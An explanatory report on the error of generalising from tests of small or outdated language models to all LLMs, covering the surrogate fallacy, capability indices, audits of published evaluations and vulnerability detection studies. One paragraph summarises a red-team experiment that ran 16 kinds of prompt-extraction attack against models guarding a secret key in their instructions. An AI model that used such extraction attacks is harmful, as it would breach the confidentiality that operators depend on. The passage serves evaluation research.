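# Testing small or old models and drawing conclusions about all LLMs

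## The error and the terms needed to describe it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text, one fragment at a time, from patterns in an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Researchers in medicine, law, education, software engineering and many other fields now test LLMs on tasks from their work and publish the scores. Each test covers a few models, on particular dates and with particular settings, but the abstract often draws a much broader conclusion, such as that LLMs are unreliable at diagnosis or cannot find security holes in code. A conclusion about "LLMs" or "AI" in general, rather than the models tested, is a class-level claim. If the tested models are small, or if better ones have already replaced them, a class-level claim can be false on the day of publication even though every number in the study is right.

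Much therefore hangs on model selection, which for an evaluator means choosing which models to test. (Statisticians use the same phrase for something unrelated, picking among candidate equations to fit a set of data.)

### The inference, step by step

The reasoning is that models M1 to Mk scored low on task T in configuration S, so LLMs cannot do T. The configuration is everything the tester sets, including the prompt, the tools the model may use, whether it works through the problem before answering, and how many attempts it gets. Getting from the scores to the conclusion takes at least four separate inferences, and a study needs evidence for each one it makes.

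One form of the error is generalizing from small models to large ones. Meta released Llama 3.1 in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A university lab that can afford to run only the smallest has no data on the largest. Another form is generalizing from old models to new ones, which happens even if the researchers do nothing wrong, because people still cite a 2024 test in 2026. People also apply results on Llama to GPT or Claude, which other companies built from other data. And they treat a score from one bare prompt, with no tools, as a measure of what the model can do under any conditions.

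*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of more than 18,000 published LLM evaluations, divides the problem a little differently. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the best model on the market at the time of the test. Tier lag means that the developer was selling a stronger model from the same family, as when someone tests GPT-4o mini while GPT-4o is available. The third component is configuration that the audited paper does not fully report. The jump between families has no separate category, because the audit compares each tested model with the best publicly available one, whoever made it.

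They also give an invented but recognisable composite example. A clinical team tests GPT-4o mini with a single plain prompt and writes in the abstract that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the headline reasonably believes it. Both statements omit a short qualifier, that the model was GPT-4o mini with reasoning off, no tools and no web search.

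Several small losses can add up to a large one. If nine features of a test each preserve 95% of the best available system's capability, and act independently, 63% is left. At 90% each, 39% is left. These figures are illustrative and don't measure any real study. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves call independence a simplification, because strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

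### What "LLMs struggle with T" commits its author to

"LLMs cannot do T" means that every model fails at T in every configuration. A handful of failures in one configuration cannot establish that, and a single success by any model in any configuration refutes it. One failing model proves "Some LLMs fail at T", and no later model can overturn it, but the statement is dull and nobody can act on it without knowing which LLMs fail. "Most LLMs fail at T" would be more useful, but it needs a count over a defined population, and the models a lab happened to have access to are not a random sample. The population also gains new models every few weeks.

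Few authors write "all LLMs". They write "LLMs struggle with T", a present-tense sentence without a quantifier, which linguists call a generic. People accept generics despite exceptions, and the number of exceptions they accept varies widely. They accept "ducks lay eggs" although about half of all ducks do not, and "sharks attack people" although *Generalizing About Striking Properties* estimates that the exceptions can reach 99%. In an example from *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, one boy who ignores trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks".

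An author who has written "LLMs struggle with T" can always answer a counterexample by saying that the sentence allowed for exceptions. Readers, though, do not take it that way. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine, worded as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The participants rated how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Readers without a graduate degree also rated the generics about a third of a point higher than psychologists did and about half a point higher than biomedical researchers did. A scientist can therefore intend a generic as a modest claim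 and not notice that readers take it more broadly.

None of the 18 sentences in that experiment concerned AI, so applying the result to "LLMs struggle with T" is an extrapolation, though it seems a fairly safe one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) gives a simple explanation for the effect of tense. "The models failed" refers to a particular sample, while "models fail" extends the finding to the present.

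### The surrogate fallacy

In computer security research, *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, calls this error the proxy or surrogate fallacy. The fallacy is generalising findings from specific LLMs to other models, often larger and more capable ones, or to entire classes of model, "without sufficient empirical validation". They found it in nearly half of the 72 security papers they reviewed.

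*Chasing Shadows* (2025), the extended version, includes the instructions reviewers used to decide whether a paper makes this error. The paper must make an explicit claim; a vague implication does not count. Testing an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and claiming that it works on GPT is a clear case. If a paper says loosely that "LLMs cannot decipher" something, the error counts as partly present. The rule also covers testing a model through its programming interface and making claims about the chat website, where the provider may add hidden instructions or filters.

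Someone can commit the fallacy without making a class-level claim, by drawing a conclusion about one named model from tests of another. A class-level claim is legitimate if the study tested enough different models to support it. The fallacy lies in the inference, so the conclusion may still be true. Every model may fail at T, but a study of one small Llama model gives no good reason to think so.

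Most complaints about the error concern weaknesses, because the best models keep improving and new releases tend to overturn claims that "LLMs cannot" do something. Generalising about strengths is just as unreliable. A hospital makes the same error if it reads that "LLMs can summarise patient records", a finding from the most expensive model on sale, and assumes that this also applies to a small model installed on its own computers.

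A newer model is not always better at a given task. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful tweets, in which the model had been named only as "GPT-4". They ran it on three OpenAI models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful tweets, a preview version from January 2024 caught 41%, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, caught 62%. The January version was the most cautious, and 96% of the tweets it flagged were hateful, against 87% for the June 2023 version. The three are not quite versions of one model, since OpenAI sold the January preview as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 is a later product. Evertz and colleagues also think better prompts could probably close much of the difference. Still, anyone who read that "GPT-4" caught 82% of hateful tweets and switched to the January version under the same name would have lost half of the detections.

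Safety properties also vary between versions of a model. In another experiment, the team gave a model a secret key to keep confidential in its instructions, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. Success rates differed between versions of the same OpenAI model released on different dates, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also differed between copies of the same Llama model at different levels of quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. The most compressed copies appeared easier to attack. A finding that the full-precision model resists prompt attacks may therefore not hold for the compressed copy that most people download.

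### Three faults that look similar

Researchers can also reach a wrong conclusion because of bad test items, leaked test data or weak elicitation. They are then wrong about the model they tested, whereas researchers who commit the surrogate fallacy can be entirely right about the models they tested.

Bad items are questions with a wrong answer key or a marking scheme that rejects correct solutions. According to Evertz and colleagues, one common source is using one LLM to label the test data for another without anyone checking the labels. Leakage means that the test questions were in the training data, so the score partly reflects memory. To measure its effect, Evertz and colleagues trained a small code model on three collections of vulnerable programs and deliberately mixed in a fifth of the test set. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults a detector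 finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and settings to get a model to show what it can do. If it is done poorly, the model fails a task it could have done. Poor elicitation is the fault most easily confused with the surrogate fallacy, because one of the four moves above, generalizing from a single configuration to all configurations, is an elicitation problem. If the same model passes once someone repairs the questions or allows it a calculator, the original test was at fault. If only a different model passes, the test was fine and the mistake was in the conclusion. A study can make both mistakes, and testing GPT-4o mini with reasoning off and no tools is probably an example.

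### Naming a model precisely

The words "small" and "old" are loose, and a few terms make them usable.

- **Family**: the models that one developer releases under a shared name and design, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Meta's Llama.
- **Tier**: a model's place within its family by capability and price. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025.
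- **Snapshot**: one fixed, dated version. The name "GPT-4" covers both gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, from March and June 2023.
- **Parameter count**: the usual measure of size. Developers publish it for Llama and similar models and mostly keep it secret for commercial ones, so for those the tier has to serve as a rough substitute.
- **Open-weight model**: one whose parameters anyone can download and run, given the hardware. Llama is an example. Users reach GPT-5 and the Claude models only through a company's service, and the company can change or withdraw them.
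- **Reasoning mode**: a setting in which the model writes out intermediate working before it answers. Some models let the user switch it on or off, or set how much working to allow.
- **Frontier model**: the most capable model available on a stated date, to the public or to selected users (the difference matters, so a careful author specifies which). For May 2026 Gringras and Salahshoor name GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the models that researchers had to reckon with.

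### A common scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ranking models by size or age does not rank them by ability. A recent cheap model can beat an older expensive one. To judge how far a tested model was from the frontier, an auditor needs a single scale for all models. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) make poor scales because within one to three years the best models score close to 100% and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

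The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which relies on overlap in the tests that models have taken. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, a statistical fit can place A and C on the same scale even though they never took the same test. Educational testers have long used this approach to compare pupils who took different exams. The fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a logistic curve to link the two.

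The raw numbers have no natural zero or unit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch therefore shifts and scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, though it could equally have chosen 0 and 1. A score of 150 therefore means nothing alone, and the ratio of 150 to 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 140 is halfway between these two anchors, and it would still be halfway if Epoch had given them other values. Because the anchors' scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

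An edition of Epoch AI's table that runs to September 2025 shows how much the details of a model's name can matter.

| What changes | Models compared | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 (all at medium reasoning effort) | 139.2, 142.0, 150.0 |
| Parameter count | Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters | 115.6, 125.6, 128.1 |
| Snapshot | Gemini 1.5 Flash of May 2024, then of September 2024 | 122.0, 129.8 |
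| Reasoning mode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, then on | 138.1, 142.5 |

Over four months, updates to Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its score by almost as much as the difference between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, though the model's name stayed the same. The same edition ranks GPT-5 nano, the bottom tier of August 2025, above GPT-4.5, which scored 136.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as a full-sized model five months before GPT-5 nano.

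The ECI gap of a study is the frontier model's score at the time of the test minus the score of the best model tested. A study whose best model was the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o (129.1), tested just after the release of GPT-5, had a gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the distance between the anchors. Both scores must come from the same edition, because Epoch refits all models together whenever new results arrive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored at most 139.2 in the 2025 table and 142.0 in Gringras and Salahshoor's data, although the model had not changed.

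Epoch holds that the ECI scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The forum post *General capability* disputes this. It compares the nearly straight line of ECI scores over time with the exponential curve of another popular measure, the length of task that a model can complete. It argues that the two are essentially the same graph with a transformed axis, and that neither really measures capability. This objection is serious for anyone who uses the ECI to argue about the speed of progress, but it matters much less to an auditor who only wants to know whether a study's best model was near the top or far below it.

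The index has other limits that matter more directly for audits. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the commercial frontier. A specialised model can also score low overall and be excellent in its own field, so a general score is a rough guide to any one task. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Finally, Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a large gap does not show that a finding is wrong. The stronger model might fail too, and someone has to run the test to find out.

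## How often published studies make the error

No one has counted the error across all research on LLMs. The best direct count covers 72 computer security papers, which human reviewers judged one by one. An audit of more than 18,000 papers measured two conditions that make the error likely: how far the tested models were behind the frontier, and how many abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

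### A count in security research

*Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz and colleagues, covers 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that tested the security or safety of an LLM or used one for security work. They were chosen from more than 1,000 candidates found by a keyword search of four leading conferences in computer security and four in software engineering. The largest group, 24 papers, dealt with the security of LLMs themselves. Another 15 used LLMs to detect software vulnerabilities.

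Fifteen researchers shared the reviewing. Two of them independently judged each paper against nine pitfalls, including the surrogate fallacy, then discussed their disagreements. Of the 648 verdicts (72 papers times nine pitfalls), only 25 had to go to a larger group.

The reviewers found the surrogate fallacy in 34 papers, or 47.2% of those reviewed. It ran through the whole of 14 papers and part of 19, and was likely in one more, though the text contained no explicit proof. The reviewers' rules marked loosely worded claims as "partly present", so a strict reader could count only the 14 clear cases, or 19% of the papers reviewed. Only five of the 34 papers discussed the problem.

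The two experts reviewing a paper often disagreed about whether it committed the surrogate fallacy. Agreement between reviewers is usually measured with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The team reports a mean kappa of 0.55 across the nine pitfalls and calls this solid, but kappa for the surrogate fallacy was 0.27, the lowest of the nine. This figure presumably describes the verdicts before discussion, since the pairs mostly agreed afterwards. The disagreement is understandable, because the verdict depends so much on how literally a reviewer takes a sentence such as "LLMs struggle with T". The discussions produced a single verdict for each paper, but a different team might well have arrived at 35% or 60%.

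The eight conferences are among the most selective in their fields, so weak peer review can't be the whole explanation. But the error may be more or less common elsewhere. Security researchers often need a model's parameters to build an attack, so they tend to test small open-weight models and may then be tempted to generalise to GPT or Claude. Medical researchers mostly test commercial chatbots, and their usual problem is that the models are old.

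### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor covered far more papers but read each one far less closely. They searched OpenAlex, a free index of research publications, for items from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched words such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". Of the 112,303 results, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Medicine supplied 6,108 of these, and the rest came from law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a mix of other fields. They first posted the audit in May 2026, and some figures changed in the September version. All the numbers below come from the September version.

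A paper's ECI gap is the highest score on Epoch's index among models the public could use on the date of the test, minus the highest score among the models the paper tested. The test date comes from the full text if it states one. Otherwise, it is estimated as 180 days before publication, which is roughly the median time from submission to publication in the collection. If the paper's highest-scoring model did not exist yet on that day, the model's release date is used instead.

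Suppose a team tests the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o in March 2026 and gives the date in its methods section. In the September 2025 edition of Epoch's table, that snapshot scores 129.1, which is 20.9 points behind GPT-5, released in August 2025. By March 2026 the gap to the frontier is larger, because developers released stronger models in the seven months after GPT-5 came out. Gringras and Salahshoor put the frontier's average rise at about 12.5 points a year, which would add about 7 points and bring the gap to roughly 28. An exact figure would require both scores from a single edition that covers early 2026.

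If the team in this example had also run Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on (142.5), the gap would fall to about 15 points, even if GPT-4o took up most of the paper. In this case, the rule favors authors. If the team had tested only GPT-4o, published in March 2026 and given no test date, the audit would use an assumed test date of September 2025 and record a gap of about 21 points. That would overstate the gap at the time of testing if the team had actually run the test in early 2025, before GPT-5 existed.

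Among the 12,668 papers with a computable gap, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers fell between 1.12 and 16.72. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median was lowest in scientific reasoning (3.09) and highest in education (12.63). In 17% of the papers the gap was exactly zero, meaning the researchers had tested the best model available.

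The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Researchers moved to newer models, but at about two thirds of the speed at which the frontier advanced. The best model tested in a paper was most often GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, GPT-4 from early 2024 until the third quarter of 2025, and GPT-4o in the first quarter of 2026, when GPT-4o was almost two years old.

The comparisons so far use the frontier on the day of the test. The gap is larger by the time a paper comes out, because the frontier has advanced since then. Measured against the frontier in the month of publication, the average gap was 7.6 points in April 2023 and 22.5 points in April 2026.

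### How much of the ten points is real

The test date is the weakest part of the calculation. Of the 4,757 papers whose full text yielded a usable answer, only 18.4% gave the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for about 94% of the papers behind the headline figure. The result depends heavily on how they estimate these dates.

| Assumed test date | Papers | Median gap (ECI points) |
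|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication (the main result) | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 12,649 | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a date | 746 | 3.52 |

In the first three rows, a stated date still replaces the assumed one wherever a paper gives it.

The 746 papers with a stated date have a median gap of 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure and very close to the figure in the row that assumes a full year between testing and publication. This may be because the typical paper takes closer to twelve months than six to get from test to publication. If so, the headline figure compares papers with models that nobody could have used when the tests were run. But authors who record a date may also be more careful in general and choose better models. The papers with available full text also lean towards 2023 and 2024, when gaps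 were mostly smaller. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that the rows contain partly different papers, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of publication delay.

The gap stays positive under every assumption tested. It also stays positive and keeps growing when Epoch's index is replaced with either of two other rankings, one based on people's votes between pairs of answers and the other on a different set of benchmarks. It seems safe to say that the typical study tests a model behind the frontier. It is much less safe to say that the model is ten points behind, and anyone who quotes that figure should also quote the 3.52.

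The name "ChatGPT" causes another problem because it doesn't identify a specific model. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the audit lists GPT-3.5 or something older as the best model tested, but only 207 of these papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others just say "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. This is a harsh reading of a paper from 2025, when ChatGPT had long been running on better models. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead matched the name to the date, the overall median gap fell only to 9.01 points. The harsh reading matters more for the extreme cases, because the 2025 and 2026 papers in this GPT-3.5-or-older group have a median gap of 29 points and make up almost half of the worst tenth of the whole collection. It probably also steepens the yearly trend, since a score fixed in June 2023 falls further behind every year, whichever model was actually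 tested.

The study also measured tier lag, the loss from testing a weaker model of the same family. The median tier gap was 12.63 points, but this covers only the 4,014 papers where a higher-scoring sibling existed, so it had to be positive and cannot show that tier lag is common. The figure also depends on one release date. Two models counted as siblings if their release dates were at most 90 days apart, and 2,588 of the 4,014 papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates the release of GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54. On one of the two alternative rankings, the median tier gap is zero.

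Finally, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to identify from each title and abstract which models the paper tested and how it worded its conclusion. They had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini but switched because of cost and coverage. For most papers, the model was not given the full text. If an abstract mentions only GPT-4 but the body also tests a newer model, the audit will miss the newer model and overstate the gap.

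Two people coded a sample by hand as a check. Their agreement on which model was a paper's main one had a kappa of 0.681, below the 0.80 the plan required. They had carried on because an earlier calculation gave 0.896. After they adopted a fixed rule of always taking the highest-scoring model, three different LLMs named the same model in 85% of a test sample. Errors in 15% of papers would not move a median of ten points to zero, but they are another reason to treat that figure as approximate.

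### Conclusions about "AI" in general

The audit's other main result is that an estimated 52.5% of abstracts make a class-level claim (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). DeepSeek flagged only about 42%. Gringras and Salahshoor compared its answers with the human coding of 231 papers and found that it missed about a quarter of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the other abstracts. The 52.5% estimate corrects for both kinds of mistake. A direct count in the hand-coded papers gives 53.2%.

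That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction uses the same 231 papers. The share also depends on who labelled the papers, and would be 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's. The plan called for an independent third person to settle disagreements, but an LLM settled them under the direction of Gringras, one of the two coders. "About half" is probably the right level of precision.

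Class-level claims are also becoming more common. In DeepSeek's uncorrected labels, the odds that an abstract makes one rise by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication. If half of the abstracts made such a claim in one year, about 55% would make one the next. In a subset of 222 hand-coded papers, human coders found such claims in 42.4% of those from 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% of those from 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek was about equally accurate in both periods, which suggests that a change in its accuracy did not produce the trend.

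The audit's 52.5% and the 47.2% from security research measure different things. The audit counts every class-level claim, including any that rest on a broad set of frontier models. The security reviewers counted claims that went beyond the evidence, including claims about a single untested model, which the audit leaves out. So 52.5% is not the share of papers that commit the surrogate fallacy, and nobody has measured that share outside security.

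The audit's closest measure of this error is a count of papers with three faults at once: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or undisclosed settings, and a class-level conclusion with no human performance for comparison. Across medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) had all three. The figure rises to 36.8% if either a class-level conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough for the third fault. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often studies make the error, because the stricter count leaves out papers that generalised from an old model but included a human comparison, while the looser count includes papers that made no class-level claim.

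#### Do weak models explain negative results?

Critics of this literature usually have in mind a paper that tests an old model, sees it fail and concludes that AI can't do the job. If such papers were typical, papers with negative conclusions should test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor expected this pattern and registered it as one of three hypotheses. They tested it by comparing papers with negative and positive conclusions, allowing for field, year and journal.

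The analysis did not find the larger gap that critics expected in papers with negative conclusions. Their gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller than that of positive papers, with a confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, so the data are compatible with no difference. A simpler analysis that ignores the journal put the negative papers 0.77 points closer to the frontier, with an interval that excludes zero. A difference of that size hardly matters, but it is in the opposite direction from what critics expected. DeepSeek's labels for positive and negative conclusions were slightly less accurate than the plan required, and the analysis omitted two planned controls, institution type and journal type, because nobody had collected the data. Still, with 12,660 papers, it would probably have detected a large effect.

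Optimistic papers therefore deserve the same look at the model list as pessimistic ones, although a gap between the tested model and stronger ones can weaken a negative conclusion more than a positive one. A model twenty points higher than GPT-4 will usually pass a test that GPT-4 passed in 2023, though the hate-speech experiment showed that there are exceptions. But a failure by GPT-4 is little evidence that the stronger model would fail too.

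Whether it actually reversed any conclusion is a question the audit leaves open, because Gringras and Salahshoor re-ran none of the 18,574 studies.

### Counting days instead of capability

A simpler approach is to ask how old the tested models were. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, did this for 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. For each study, he counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, about nine months, and the range was 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model already had a successor in the same family. Only three had clearly re-run any of their tests on a newer model.

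Journal articles typically tested older models than preprints, which authors post online without waiting for peer review. The newest model in each study had a median age of 395 days in the 25 journal articles and 56 days in the 14 preprints. One journal article appeared three days after acceptance, and its newest model was still about 287 days old. Some preprints also relied on old models. In three that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

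Iacono states plainly that these figures are not estimates for research in general. He picked the 40 studies for variety, used ChatGPT to help find candidates, and coded them without a second reader. He produced the whole paper in two days. The paper is useful because he published the coding for every study, so anyone can check or dispute a case.

Age in days also doesn't account for a model's tier. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, so a study of either one gets the same age, although Opus was clearly the stronger model. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore made the ECI gap their main measure and kept age as a cross-check. Age is easier to calculate because it requires only two dates, while an ECI gap requires a score for every model and has all the weaknesses of the index.

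*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026*, posted by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif in September 2026, also uses age to measure the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor report in their latest version that it covers 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and defines the lag as the age of the newest named model on the day each study came out. This lag is growing too. The result supports the general picture, since it comes from a different team, index and measure. It is not a replication, though, because slower journals alone could increase the lag from release to publication, while the ECI gap aims to describe the choice that researchers had on the day they ran the test.

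### Why researchers test old models

Publication delay is the most obvious proposed cause, and the only one on which there is much data. The difference Iacono found between journals and preprints is what one would expect if peer review makes the evidence older, although he chose the studies by hand and journals may attract different work. Delay cannot explain the whole gap, because the 746 papers with stated test dates have a median ECI gap of 3.52 points on the day of the test, before any time in review. How much of the rest comes from slow publication and how much from the choice of model is unknown, because so few authors give the test date.

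Cost is another plausible reason. The best models are expensive to run over thousands of questions, and a research grant may not cover this. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access, but they have no evidence of how much difference it would make. They planned to recompute the gap against models priced at no more than ten times a cheap one, but couldn't because they had no record of each model's price on each date.

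Cost may not be the main cause. On Epoch's index, even GPT-5 nano, the cheapest of the GPT-5 models, scores ten points higher than the last snapshot of GPT-4o, so a team with little money could have closed much of its gap by switching to a newer cheap model. Many of the papers from early 2026 still had GPT-4o or even GPT-4 as their best model. Some of those teams presumably ran their tests before GPT-5 nano came out, and others may have wanted to compare their results with earlier studies.

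Apart from price, researchers may lack access to a model because developers don't offer every model in every country and sometimes limit a new one to selected customers. (The audit counts only publicly available models as the frontier, so restricted releases don't enlarge the gap.) Researchers in places with poor access may be the furthest behind, and they may also be missing from the data, because the audit excluded papers not in English, which OpenAlex covers poorly anyway. Comparing rich and poor institutions would have helped, but institution type is one of the controls that Gringras and Salahshoor didn't collect.

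The remaining explanation is habit, where people test the model they know or the one that earlier papers used. All 40 of Iacono's studies included an OpenAI model. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of those tested in 4,609 clinical papers. Habit could explain these figures, but so could OpenAI's large market share, or a sensible decision to test what patients and doctors use, just as well. No one has asked a sample of authors why they picked their models, which would be the simplest way to find out.

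It is also unclear why papers word their findings as claims about LLMs in general. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that some authors think one model represents the rest, some follow the usual style of abstracts, and a few want attention. They did not test these explanations.

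## Vulnerability detection as a worked case

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. Finding these flaws takes skilled people a lot of time, so in 2023 security researchers began to test on a large scale whether LLMs could do it. Two years later, many of them had concluded from experiments, some very careful, that LLMs are bad at it. But weak models explain only part of the low scores. Researchers also gave the models too little code, used models that couldn't process all the code they were given, or checked the answers against wrong labels, and separating these causes takes some work.

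### The usual test

In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the source code of one function, a named block of code that does one job, and asks whether it is vulnerable, yes or no. Most of the functions come from open-source C or C++ projects whose developers found a flaw and fixed it. The version before the fix counts as vulnerable and the version after it counts as safe.

Researchers usually report precision, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of vulnerable functions that it catches. F1, which combines the two, is easy to misread. If half of the functions in a test are vulnerable, a program that answers "vulnerable" every time has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than many LLMs have scored.

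A paired test removes the reward for answering "vulnerable" every time. The researcher asks the model separately about the code before and after a fix, which may change only a single line. The model gets credit only if it flags the old version and clears the new one. Answering by coin toss gets about a quarter of the pairs right, and always giving the same answer gets none.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

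The first large study had fairly hopeful results. In *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 16 LLMs, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open-weight models such as Llama 2, Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B. The code came partly from real software and partly from capture-the-flag contests, in which players look for flaws that organisers have planted in small programs.

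On the contest code, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at detecting vulnerable functions than the best of three older deep-learning detectors, while the open-weight LLMs did worse than two of those detectors. On real software, every LLM did poorly when given only a single function, often because it tended to answer that the function was not vulnerable. Gao and colleagues still wrote of "untapped potential", and noted that open-weight models remained well behind GPT-3.5 despite claims that they had caught up. Someone who tested only Llama 2 in 2023 would have been much more pessimistic about LLMs than someone who tested GPT-4.

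*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, March 2024) introduced PrimeVul, an unusually carefully labelled dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. The paper tested seven models: CodeT5 (60 million parameters), CodeBERT and UniXcoder (125 million each), StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 (7 billion each), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The five small models received extra training on the task, but the best of them correctly judged only 3% of the pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The GPT models, which were only prompted, did somewhat better but still poorly.

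| Model and prompt | Both versions right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both versions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that useful detection was a long way off and that "fundamentally new approaches may be needed".

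It is misleading to call GPT-4 "worse than guessing" at detecting vulnerabilities, even though it got only 12.9% of the pairs right, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. GPT-4 mostly failed to react to the fix. It gave both versions the same answer in 79% of the pairs, which counts as wrong, while random guessing does so only about half the time. When its two answers differed, they were the right way round 61% of the time. Counting each function separately, GPT-4 answered 52% correctly, slightly better than chance.

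The table also shows how much the prompt mattered. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's share of correct pairs was roughly double GPT-3.5's. Switching GPT-4's prompt from worked examples to step-by-step reasoning raised the share by even more.

Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4 when it was at or near the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Their result applied to the best models of the day, but it became misleading when people kept quoting it after better models came out.

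A study from September 2024 is closer to the error that this report describes. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2024), in *VulnLLMEval*, collected 307 real vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They tested ten open-weight models:

- CodeLlama with 7 and 34 billion parameters
- Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion
- Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion
- Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion
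- Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B

Zibaeirad and Vieira write in their abstract that "LLMs often struggle" to distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. But they didn't test any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, or even the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They explain that they left out ChatGPT because they mainly wanted to demonstrate the benchmark. That is a good reason for their choice of models, but results from these models don't support a conclusion about LLMs in general.

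The models they did test couldn't do the task. On average, the ten models were right about 66.5% of the vulnerable code blocks and 33.2% of the patched ones, as expected from models that label two thirds of all code vulnerable regardless of its contents. When Zibaeirad and Vieira named the suspected flaw in the question and grouped the code by how many files and functions it spanned, precision ranged from 39% to 57%, around the 50% expected from guessing.

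A summary table in the paper lists a precision of 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the same prompts. That figure can't be right if the model's precision was between 47% and 53% at every level of complexity, since the three levels together make up the whole dataset. The average accuracy with these prompts was about 49%, which supports the lower figures.

### How the results became a consensus

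In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (April 2025), Li, Xu and colleagues challenged what they saw as a consensus among security researchers on three points. LLMs were "unreliable", no better than chance at detecting vulnerabilities; they were "insensitive", unable to tell patched code from the vulnerable original; and they had "plateaued", so that larger or more capable models did no better than small ones.

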